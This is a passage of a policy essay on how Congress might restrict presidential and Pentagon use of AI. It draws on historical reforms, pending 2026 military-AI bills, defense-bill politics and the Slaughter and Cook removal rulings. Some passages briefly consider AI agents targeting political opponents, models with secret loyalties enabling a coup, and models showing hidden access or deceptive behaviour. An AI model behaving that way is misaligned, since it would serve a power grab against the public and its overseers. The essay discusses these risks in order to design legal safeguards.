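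Bans on spending have also worked better than duties to spend. In the summer of 1973 Congress cut off money for combat in Indochina, and Nixon stopped bombing Cambodia on 15 August, the deadline. He accepted the ban because it was in a bill that kept the government funded. Trump later accepted limits on American involvement in the war in Yemen for a similar reason. He vetoed a resolution to end that involvement, but Anderson notes that its supporters then put narrower limits into annual defense bills, which Trump needed for other reasons. Spending money in violation of such a ban is a crime, although prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone with it.

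The war powers and emergencies laws work only if a majority in Congress votes to enforce them each time, and since Chadha that has usually meant a two-thirds majority. The records law depends on the president's good faith. Seven laws are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a limit on government AI is unlikely to work if it needs a later vote to take effect.

### Partisanship and the later scandals

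When the House overrode Nixon's war powers veto, Democrats held about 240 seats, so at least 40 Republicans voted against their own president. The Iran war was a similar test. Anger over the war contributed heavily to the Republicans' midterm defeats on 3 November 2026. Sixteen days later the Senate voted 51 to 48 to reject another resolution to end the war. Only three Republicans supported the resolution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*, one fewer than in June.

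Political support for the Presidential Records Act also seems to have weakened. When Bush narrowed public access to presidential papers, members of both parties criticised him, held hearings and introduced bills to reverse the change. Point of Order's *OLC's Attack on the Presidential Records Act* (2026) contrasts that response with the much weaker one to an Office of Legal Counsel opinion that rejected the entire act.

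Scandals since 2001 have still produced some limits. After photographs from Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq showed American soldiers abusing detainees, the Senate voted 90 to 9 in 2005 to add a ban on cruel treatment to a military spending bill. President Bush signed the ban but reserved the right to interpret it in line with his powers as president. In 2015 Congress restricted all government interrogators to the methods in the Army's manual, writing into law an order that President Obama had issued on his second full day in office.

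In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed that the agency was collecting the phone records of nearly all Americans. A reform bill failed in the Senate in 2014, two votes short of the 60 it needed. It passed in 2015 by 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate, largely because the legal authority behind the programme was about to expire. Without a new law, supporters of surveillance would have lost the programme. The USA FREEDOM Act ended the bulk collection, and the NSA gave up the smaller replacement within four years. Snowden also exposed the NSA's collection of foreigners' messages from American internet companies, which picks up Americans' messages too. Congress renewed that power in 2018 and 2024. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant to search those messages for information about Americans failed in the House on a 212 to 212 vote.

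The attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 was the closest the United States has come to the abuse that coup laws are meant to prevent, yet Congress changed very little. Senate Republicans blocked an independent commission to investigate the attack. In December 2021 the House passed the Protecting Our Democracy Act, which would have tightened the impoundment law and protected inspectors general, but only one Republican voted for it and the Senate never passed it.

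Congress did pass the Electoral Count Reform Act, as part of a government funding bill in December 2022. The act dealt with the method Trump's allies had tried to use. It confirms that the vice president has no power to reject electoral votes and raises the number of members needed to force a debate on a state's votes from one in each chamber to a fifth of each. It also gives candidates a fast route to federal court if a governor certifies the wrong result.

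Republicans had their own reason to support the narrow act, since Vice President Kamala Harris, a Democrat, would preside over the next electoral vote count, in January 2025. The House's broader package would have limited presidents in many ways while Republicans were defending Trump. Members could vote for the narrow act without passing judgment on him, and it protected both parties at the next election.

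South Korea acted faster after President Yoon's short-lived martial law in December 2024, when he sent troops to the parliament building. By July 2025 its legislature had barred soldiers and police from entering the building without the speaker's approval. By then a court had removed Yoon, and his opponents held both the legislature and the presidency.

### What an AI scandal would have to reveal

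Each of these scandals came to light through a document or a person. Activists stole files from an FBI office in 1971, a White House aide told senators about Nixon's tapes in 1973, and Snowden copied the NSA's slides. If AI agents picked the president's opponents for tax audits, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine, there might be no clerk to testify or memo to leak.

Outsiders might still notice a pattern, such as more audits for the president's opponents, but the pattern could have an innocent explanation. In 2013 an inspector general reported that the IRS had used names such as "Tea Party" to pick out conservative groups for extra scrutiny. Democrats and Republicans argued for years over whether this was political targeting or clumsy sorting. A later report found that officials had also used names associated with the left. Congress passed only a few narrow provisions, even though there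 were emails and witnesses.

To change votes in both parties, an AI scandal would probably have to reveal who gave the system its instructions, what those instructions were, and which people were harmed. It would help if the abuse had occurred under presidents of both parties, like the abuses the Church Committee documented.

Reform might also be more likely when members of Congress are among the victims, though the record is uneven. In 2014 the CIA admitted searching computers that Senate staff were using to investigate it, and no major reform followed. In November 2025, after senators learned that prosecutors investigating Trump had obtained their phone records, Congress used a funding bill to let senators sue for at least $500,000 over such searches. The provision did not cover ordinary citizens, and a week later the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal it.

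Forethought is more hopeful about evidence, because AI systems write out their reasoning and create records that other AI systems can search. This could make an AI plot easier to reconstruct than a conversation between two officials, but only if the records are kept and someone outside the executive can read them. Nixon's tapes survived because he hadn't destroyed them before investigators learned of them, and a hostile executive could have its AI logs deleted automatically every night. A law requiring the logs to be kept would therefore have to pass before the scandal it is meant to expose.

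### When a crisis enlarges the presidency instead

The attacks of September 2001 had the opposite effect from Watergate. Within a week Congress authorised the use of force, with one dissenting vote across both chambers, and presidents of both parties later relied on that law for operations in many countries. In October Congress passed the Patriot Act, by 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate, which widened the government's surveillance powers. Justice Department officials had wanted some of its provisions for years. Either side can pass a law more easily after a crisis if it already has a draft, but the executive has far more lawyers to write drafts.

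Whether Congress limits or expands executive power after a crisis seems to depend on whom the public blames. In 1974 the public blamed the president, while in 2001 it blamed a foreign enemy and looked to the president for protection. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid, the kind of emergency that Rozenshtein fears, would be much more like 2001. Even a scandal inside government could lead Congress to expand executive power if officials blamed a rogue AI system or a careless company and asked for control of the most capable models to prevent a repeat.

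Advocates of limits would then be bargaining over an expansion of power, and one useful precedent is the Patriot Act of 2001. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, insisted on expiry dates for parts of the act. Congress later made most of those parts permanent, but the authority that the NSA used to collect phone records kept its expiry date, which gave reformers a chance to push for limits in 2015.

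## What could Congress pass, and by which route?

Between March and June 2026, Democrats in Congress introduced five bills to limit how the Pentagon uses AI, after it broke with the AI company Anthropic over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. None has become law, but in June the Republican-controlled Senate Armed Services Committee put much of one into the annual defense authorization bill, a must-pass bill that sets military policy. The committee's choices are the best guide to what Congress would accept.

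### Five bills about the Pentagon

Four of the bills rest on explicit bans.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main bans | Waivers and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin (Democrat) | AI that launches nuclear weapons, monitors people in the US without an individual legal basis, or kills without appropriate human judgment | The defense secretary can waive the ban on killing for a year at a time |
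| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand (Democrat) | AI that launches or targets nuclear weapons; AI tracking, risk scores and dossiers on Americans; most autonomous weapons | Cyber defense; specific threats to the military; some defensive weapons; any weapon Congress approves |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act | Schiff (Democrat) | AI profiling of people for using their rights; inferring emotions, religion or politics; tracking locations without legal authority | Cyber tools, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons |
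| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed (Democrats) | AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons, monitors people in the US without a warrant, or kills without appropriate human judgment | Surveillance that follows "applicable provisions of law"; ten exceptions to the weapons reviews |

Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, both Democrats, wrote the fifth, the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the bill relies mainly on rules for design, testing and training, and would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions. Kelly is working with a Republican, Tom Cotton, on a separate bill, but it would only require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the people who use it.

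The bills differ most in their surveillance bans. Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would forbid the Pentagon from using AI solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, and the bill's waiver doesn't apply to this ban. The ban is close to the one on tracking people for exercising their rights, which Trump rescinded in June. The Coons–Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would require a warrant, but its exception for activities that follow applicable law leaves the ban with little to forbid, since a president's lawyers would call any surveillance programme lawful.

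Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026* has the most detailed bans, and it is the only bill whose limits also bind other agencies when the Pentagon shares an AI product with them. The other bills would let the Pentagon's civilian partners do what the Pentagon itself may not. But the HALO Act has a serious drafting problem. It exempts unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons from the surveillance bans as well as the weapons rules. Read literally, this exempts surveillance drones and any AI agent that compiles dossiers by itself. Schiff probably didn't intend this, and a one-line amendment could fix it.

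Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* goes furthest on weapons. Under it, the Pentagon could not field an autonomous weapon outside the listed exceptions until Congress passed a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the approval would lapse after three years. Chadha would not weaken this rule, because the president would need Congress's vote before he could act. But the bill is the hardest to pass. When Gillibrand announced it, no other lawmaker had signed on, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defense bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

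Coons and Reed chose a weaker mechanism. Under their last exception, the defense secretary could exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if he judged it safer than the alternatives, notified the defense committees, and none objected within 30 days. A single committee's objection is the kind of veto that Chadha ruled out. Since 1983 presidents have often treated such clauses as requiring only that they notify Congress. Agencies still tend to respect a committee's objection because the committees also influence their budgets, but a hostile executive would have less reason to do so.

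The ban on killing without "appropriate levels of human judgment" also has a gap. The Coons–Reed bill lists two such levels, but both describe how dangerous a weapon would be if it failed, rather than what the human has to do. One critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called the undefined word "appropriate" in Slotkin's bill a loophole that could make it meaningless. In the same article, Klare thought the conditions for exceptions were strict, but conceded that a determined Pentagon would always find a way around Congress.

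### What the Senate committee kept

The committee finished its draft of the 2027 bill on 10 June, two days after Coons and Reed introduced theirs. The Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority accepted text that largely tracks the Coons–Reed bill, with substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill, into the base text, the draft that members then amend. Slotkin took this as a sign of agreement between the parties. She told NOTUS that a controversial provision would not have made it into the base text (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

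The draft writes Directive 3000.09's review process into law and improves on the Coons–Reed wording. Commanders would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and stop it from using force, which makes "human judgment" more specific. The military would have to record how a system selects targets, and a central repository would collect reports of failures. According to Just Security, the draft keeps all three of Slotkin's bans and drops her waiver.

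The committee left out the more specific limits on domestic surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, but the Arms Control Association finds it less specific than the protections in the other Democratic bills. The committee also left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The omitted provisions mattered most for preventing a seizure of power, because the review of autonomous weapons would be only a minor obstacle to a president who wanted to identify and follow his opponents.

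Republicans gave up little by accepting the rest. During the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon said its guidelines already barred mass surveillance and autonomous decisions to kill, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) lists other things the administration could welcome, including a plan to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed" and a provision codifying part of Trump's order restricting defense contractors' dividends and share buybacks.

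The draft is also weak on enforcement. The Pentagon's own testing office would have to check that the weapons work as intended, but the president's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. A president could therefore obey the law on paper while leaving the office too few staff to run the tests.

### Where the defense bill stands

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense authorization bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). Negotiators from both chambers normally settle a compromise that goes to a vote in December or January. If Congress doesn't pass one before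 its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill dies, and committees with Democratic chairs will start again in the next Congress.

The negotiators have to reconcile two approaches. The Senate committee would write the rules into the statute. The House bill, in a provision championed by the Democrat Sara Jacobs, would instead order the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and list the topics it must cover, such as human responsibility and audit records. If the House approach wins, the Pentagon will have to have a policy on each topic, but it can make the policy as weak as it likes and rewrite it later. Another Jacobs provision, on reporting AI failures, overlaps with the Senate's repository and should survive more easily.

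Both parties usually vote for the defense bill, so it is a good place to put limits that couldn't pass alone, but it had less support in 2026. The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9, Sureka reported for Traders Union. In 2025 the vote was 26 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. In the House committee, votes against the bill rose from two to 12, all from Democrats, according to MeriTalk. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2026, so they needed at least seven Democrats to overcome a filibuster. This gave Democrats some power to insist on the AI provisions, if enough of them were willing to vote for the rest of the bill.

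The annual defense bill is one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. The 2026 version, which Trump signed in December 2025, is a useful precedent because it bans the Pentagon from using AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But this ban restricts foreign suppliers, so presidents have little reason to resist it.

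Defense spending bills offer a second route. Congress can forbid the use of money for a purpose, as it did in 1973 to stop the bombing of Cambodia, and the ban takes effect without the executive branch writing a rule. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft on 15 November, six weeks into the budget year it was meant to fund. In 2025 the military ran on temporary funding for a whole year for the first time, according to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). Temporary funding usually extends the old conditions and adds few new ones, so this route is often unavailable. Spending bans also normally expire after a year.

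### Can Congress limit the commander in chief?

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and a president who dislikes these limits could argue that Congress may decide whether to fund an army but not how he uses it. Justice Department lawyers made a similar argument in 2002, saying that the law against torture could not constitutionally restrict interrogations the president ordered in wartime. The department withdrew that opinion two years later.

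The main reply is that the Constitution also gives Congress the power to make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". The Supreme Court has enforced limits set by Congress on military action since Little v. Barreme (1804). Congress had authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing *to* French ports, and President Adams's orders extended this to ships sailing *from* them. A captain who seized such a ship had to pay damages, even though he had followed orders. In Hamdan v. Rumsfeld (2006), the Court stopped President Bush's military trials at Guantánamo Bay partly because they broke rules set by Congress. The legal scholars David Barron and Martin Lederman found in 2008 that presidents rarely claimed a right to ignore such statutes before the middle of the twentieth century.

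Congress's power probably stops short of directing a battle. A law telling a general which hill to take would be hard to defend, while rules on testing weapons look much like the rules Congress has always made for the military. A ban on domestic monitoring is even further from battlefield command. The most doubtful proposal, which none of the five bills contains, would require the president to get approval for his orders to use force from someone he can't replace.

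The sponsors have mostly avoided this fight. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says the decision to launch nuclear weapons should stay "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". The ban therefore protects the president's authority, so he has little reason to veto it. For the same reason, it would not stop a president from giving a disastrous order himself.

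A president can act on this argument without winning it in court. He can sign a bill and announce that he will read certain provisions in line with his constitutional powers, as Bush did with the ban on cruel treatment. When Trump signed the defense bill for 2019, he listed dozens of provisions he would treat this way. The objection is therefore a bigger threat to enforcement than to passage.

### Would limits slow the military?

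Critics of strict human review of targeting have a reasonable argument. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites American engineers who expect targeting systems to go from 400 targets to 5,000, a rate they admit is beyond human scope, and concludes that the military will have to compromise on either speed or review. Just Security reports that in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the United States selected more than 1,000 targets, about ten times as many as it could process before it had the Maven targeting system.

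Human review is more feasible than this suggests. If a person spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets a day, the military would need about 42 reviewers on duty at all times. For 5,000 targets a day it would need about 208. An hour may be too short for a difficult target, and a review needs intelligence that may arrive late, but a military with more than a million people on active duty could find the staff for planned strikes. It can't review targets this way when missiles are already in the air, which is why Coons and Reed, Schiff and Gillibrand all make exceptions for weapons that intercept them.

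Speed also brings risks. In early testing, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. These figures are a poor guide to current systems, which have improved a great deal, but they show why a commander would want to test a system in the conditions where he plans to use it. In their summary of the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) accept that China and Russia are moving fast and that the United States must too, but argue that speed without care is dangerous in such a new field.

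The missile problem is not an argument against limits on domestic surveillance, because barring the Pentagon from compiling dossiers on protesters would not make soldiers fire more slowly. Supporters would do better to put the surveillance limits and the weapons limits in separate provisions, so that opponents can't use the missile problem to remove both.

### Bills aimed at AI companies

Some bills, such as the bipartisan Lieu–Moran bill on shutting down AI systems, restrict the companies that build AI instead of the officials who use it. A shutdown law could help against a corporate coup, because someone outside the company could turn off its secretly loyal models. Whether it would also help a hostile president depends on who can order a shutdown.

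The executive already has some power to shut down AI models. In June 2026 the administration used export rules to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both from all users. A statute that let a cabinet secretary order shutdowns directly would make this easier, and a president could use it to threaten any company whose models refused his orders. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring a judge's approval, except for a few days in an emergency, and by making the government give its evidence to both parties' leaders. A president might well prefer a statute that didn't require a judge's approval, and so might members of Congress who worry more about runaway AI than about the president.

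Gillibrand's bill would place a safer duty on companies. Pentagon suppliers of the most advanced models would have to report thefts and tampering within 72 hours, and newly discovered hidden access or deceptive behaviour within seven days. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. Congress would learn about a possible secret loyalty without giving the president any new power over the company, although the reports would go to his defense secretary first.

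Even laws on companies are hard to pass. In September 2026 opponents blocked attempts to fast-track AI safety bills. The Senate usually fast-tracks bills by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, so a failed attempt is weak evidence about how many votes a bill has. A contested bill needs days of debate that Senate leaders would rather use for something else, which is another reason to attach it to a bill they have to pass.

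### Older limits on emergencies and troops

Bills that have nothing to do with AI would limit many of the powers that AI would enlarge. The broadest is the Protecting Our Democracy Act, which the House passed 220 to 208 after the Capitol attack. Among other things, it would have put time limits on emergencies, strengthened Congress's subpoenas, and declared that a president can't pardon himself. Nearly every part responded to something Trump had done, and Adam Kinzinger was the only Republican who voted for it.

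Parts of the package have done better alone. In 2019 Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, proposed that an emergency end after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue it. The president would need a majority of both chambers to keep an emergency in place, whereas opponents now need a veto-proof majority to end one. In 2024, committees in both chambers approved similar bills with wide support from both parties, but neither reached a floor vote.

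Members' votes on emergencies also depend on which party holds the White House. Twelve Republican senators voted to end Trump's border emergency in 2019, but most sided with him. Many more Republicans backed limits on emergencies when Joe Biden was president. It might therefore make sense to delay the start of Lee's rule until January 2029, when the next presidential term begins.

Reform of the Insurrection Act has much less Republican support in Congress. Senator Richard Blumenthal's 2025 bill would narrow the grounds for using troops at home, limit how long they could stay, and let courts review the decision, but its sponsors were all Democrats. There is more agreement outside Congress. In 2024 a group led by Bob Bauer, who was President Obama's White House counsel, and Jack Goldsmith, who led the Office of Legal Counsel under President George W. Bush, recommended a time limit and clearer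 grounds.

Congress has already used defense bills to change the Insurrection Act twice. The bill for 2007 made it easier for a president to send troops into a state after a disaster, an epidemic or a terrorist attack without the governor's request. Governors of both parties protested, and Congress repealed the change in the bill for 2008. The repeal is encouraging because President Bush signed it, giving up a power he had held for little more than a year. But must-pass bills can also expand presidential power, as the 2007 bill did, and few members noticed that change at the time.

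### Public opinion

Most Americans support the idea of regulating AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. The Pew Research Center found that 58% worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI, and 21% that it would do too much.

These questions were about AI in general, and people may have had companies in mind. Polling on presidential power is less encouraging. In a 2024 AP-NORC poll, only about two in ten Americans thought it would be good for the next president to change policy without waiting for Congress or the courts. When the pollsters named Trump, nearly six in ten Republicans thought it would be good, and when they named Biden, about four in ten Democrats did. A campaign for limits on government AI would probably do best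 without naming a president, but the sitting president's opponents will be the people most eager to run it.

### The votes in 2027

After the midterms, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and a majority in the House, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029. The table assumes that every member attends and every Democrat votes for the limit.

| Route | Senate votes needed | Republican senators needed | Main obstacle |
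|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bill that Trump signs | 60 | 4 | Persuading him to sign |
| Separate bill over his veto | 67 | 11 | 290 votes in the House |
| Separate bill after abolishing the filibuster | 51 | None | His veto |
| Limit inside a defense or spending bill | 60 | 4 | Negotiators may trade it away; he may veto the whole bill |

The best recent measure of Republican dissent is the Senate votes on the Iran war, in which four Republicans broke with Trump in June and three in November. Overcoming a filibuster would take four Republican votes, and overriding a veto would take far more.

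Overriding a veto in the new Senate would take about as many Republicans as the twelve who voted in 2019 to end Trump's border emergency. Twelve would bring the total to 68 votes, one more than needed, but at least half of those senators have since left. Roger Wicker, who remains, chaired the Armed Services Committee when it adopted the Coons–Reed text. An override would be harder in the House, where only 14 Republicans voted to override Trump's veto on the border emergency. If Democrats held 240 seats, for example, they would need 50 Republicans.

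Congress overrode a Trump veto once in his first term, on the defense bill for 2021. He had vetoed it partly because it would rename army bases that honoured Confederate officers and did not repeal a law protecting internet companies. The House voted 322 to 87 to override and the Senate 81 to 13. The bill also required troops and federal officers to wear visible identification when responding to civil disturbances. Congress added this requirement after unidentified officers appeared at protests in Washington in 2020. Few Republicans would have defied Trump over that requirement alone, but more than a hundred in the House did so to save the whole bill.

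In 2027 Democrats will chair the committees that write the defense bill, so they can put Slotkin's ban on monitoring protected activities into the base text, and Republicans would have to argue for removing it. Democrats could also repeat the ban in the spending bills. Trump could veto either one, but he would then have to explain to the military why he had blocked its bill to keep the right to watch protesters with AI. He might instead sign the bill and issue a statement reserving his powers. The ban would still be law under his successors, which is more than a separate bill is likely to achieve before 2029.

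## Can an independent AI watchdog survive the president's removal power?

Even if Trump signed a ban on monitoring protesters with AI, someone would have to check whether agencies obeyed it. For most of the past century, Congress gave jobs like this to independent commissions, whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out that design for agencies that use executive power. Congress can probably still create an AI watchdog that the president can't dismiss, but only if it is a court or if it inspects and reports without giving orders.

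### From a postmaster to a trade commission

The Constitution provides for impeachment but doesn't mention a president's power to dismiss officials. Supporters of unitary executive theory derive that power from the opening words of Article II, which vest "the executive Power" in a president. They reason that anyone else who uses executive power does so on the president's behalf.

The Court adopted much of this view in Myers v. United States (1926). Woodrow Wilson had dismissed a postmaster without the Senate's consent, though an 1876 law required it. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, held that the law was unconstitutional.

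Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935) made a large exception to the president's removal power. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt named none of these. Humphrey soon died, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that the commission mainly assisted Congress and the courts. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model, including those that regulate nuclear power and labour relations.

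Later rulings narrowed the exception. In 2010 the Court struck down a double layer of removal protection for an accounting board, and in 2020 it struck down removal protection for the single director of a consumer finance agency. In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts followed the 1935 ruling and sided with her.

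### Why the Court overruled its 1935 decision

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution's drafters chose a single president over a council so that the public would know whom to blame. He added that a president can't execute every law alone, and that assistants he couldn't dismiss could use his power against his wishes. Roberts also relied on the first Congress, which created the earliest departments in 1789. After a long debate, it worded those laws to assume that the president could already dismiss the departments' heads.

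The FTC itself was an easy case for Roberts. It writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies under about 80 statutes, and he considered all of this executive power. He also denied that independence takes an agency out of politics, because Congress gains the influence that the president loses. He cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenters, to support this point.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution leaves the question to Congress and the president, who had agreed on such agencies for well over a century. She read the Congress of 1789 as deciding only that a president could dismiss officials when the law didn't mention dismissal. She thought accountability to the president should be weighed against stability and impartiality, and she pointed out that presidents already influence independent agencies through budgets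 and the choice of chair. She also warned that other safeguards would fail, since reserving seats for the opposition party achieves little if the president can dismiss whoever holds them. The FTC had only two of its five commissioners left.

The majority is right that the 1935 description of the FTC doesn't fit the agency that exists now, and the dissent doesn't really contest this. The dissent is more persuasive about 1789, when nobody had to decide whether Congress could require a reason for a dismissal. But six justices voted against Slaughter, so anyone drafting an AI law has to work within the majority's rule.

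Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, saw a danger in the result because presidents now control the broad powers to make rules and judge disputes that Congress gave independent agencies. Congress probably granted those powers because it thought presidents wouldn't control them, and any president would be likely to veto a bill that took them back. If a new AI commission licensed models, a president could dismiss its members, approve the models he liked and delay the others, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto of a bill to stop him.

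### Could an AI regulator copy the Federal Reserve?

On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud. The law lets the president dismiss a governor only "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices held that she was first entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to reply, which a social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not provide.

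Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that her protection was unconstitutional, and Roberts responded by citing the history of the early national banks. In 1791 the first Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders, because Alexander Hamilton feared that even the suspicion of political meddling would ruin its credit. When Congress chartered a second bank in 1816, the president appointed only five of its 25 directors. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve follows this tradition.

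An AI regulator could make a similar argument. If people suspected that the president controlled tests of government AI, they would have little reason to trust the results, much as Hamilton's investors would have distrusted a politically run bank. But the argument lacks a founding-era precedent, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for one. The nearest precedent on the use of force favors oversight by Congress, since the Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time.

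Congress couldn't simply give the watchdog's job to the Federal Reserve either. In a footnote, Roberts declined to endorse giving the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and checking the Pentagon's AI for secret loyalties would clearly be such a power. The Fed's exception also seems to have narrow support on the Court, because only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in both cases.

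Cook's case shows how to draft protection for any watchdog whose officials can lawfully be shielded from removal. If the statute gives them fixed terms and allows dismissal only "for cause," they have a right to notice and a hearing even if the statute doesn't mention one, and a judge can keep them in office while a lawsuit over the dismissal continues.

### What happened to the existing watchdogs

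The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the closest existing model for an AI watchdog. Congress created it after the attacks of September 2001 to review counterterrorism programmes. Its members can read classified files but can't order an agency to do anything. In January 2014, the board concluded by three votes to two that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records was illegal. Congress ended the collection the following year.

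In January 2025 the White House emailed the board's three Democrats asking them to resign, and Trump dismissed them when they refused. That left one member on a five-seat board that needs three to act. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and that the third, Sharon Bradford Franklin, did not join them. In May Judge Reggie Walton ruled the dismissals illegal and ordered the two men's reinstatement (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit suspended his ruling on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), then waited for the decision in *Slaughter*. Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief supporting the two men. In November 2026 James was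 still urging the appeals court to protect the board, and warned that the case could affect other agencies (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) could lose their removal case for two reasons. First, Congress never expressly protected them from dismissal, and the Justice Department argues that it is implausible to infer such protection, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). A clearer statute would fix that, but the second problem, which is constitutional, is harder. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left Congress free to set up independent agencies that help it with its own work, and left open the status of bodies that use no executive power. It helps the board that it gives no orders, but its statute places it within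 the executive branch, where it advises the president as well as Congress. An AI watchdog would be safer if it worked for Congress alone.

Presidents have always been able to dismiss inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, without cause. They only have to give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email without doing either. Eight sued, and that September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law. She refused to reinstate them because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later. In Cook's case a missed procedure kept her in her job because the president also needed a good reason to dismiss her, which he did not need for the inspectors general.

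The 2022 law's rule on temporary replacements may do more good. When an inspector general leaves, a deputy or someone else from the inspectors' offices normally takes over, so a president can't immediately install a political aide, though he can still nominate one for the permanent post. *The Anti-Corruption Tracker* (Schulkin, Markopoulos and Nir, 2026) follows the wider erosion of oversight within the executive branch.

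Trump also removed every member of the Election Assistance Commission, a bipartisan body that sets voluntary standards for voting machines. *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (Blacksberg, 2026) examined the consequences less than two weeks after Slaughter. Career staff can keep the commission running, but the vacancies could affect decisions on voting technology, according to *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

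### Where Congress could still put an AI watchdog

Calls for independent oversight have continued. *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* (Bloch-Wehba 2026) proposes it for the Privacy Act, and *Guardrails for Democracy* (Starr 2026) urges Congress to strengthen it more broadly. After *Slaughter*, anyone designing such a body has to choose between one whose members the president can dismiss and one with little power to give orders.

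| Design | What it can see | What it can stop | How a president could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office inside Congress | Agency records, with gaps for intelligence | Nothing | Withhold records; nominate a friendly head |
| Court of sitting judges | What the government submits | Any use that needs the court's order | Act without applying |
| Reports owed to committees | What insiders notice | Nothing directly | Tell officials to keep quiet |
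| Certificate required by statute | Evidence that agencies submit | Uncertified systems | Appoint loyal members; ignore the rule |
| Outside auditors | Suppliers' models and records | Purchases, if the law requires an audit | Cancel contracts; refuse security clearances |
| State bodies | Filings by companies | Some conduct by companies | Sue the state; ask Congress to override it |

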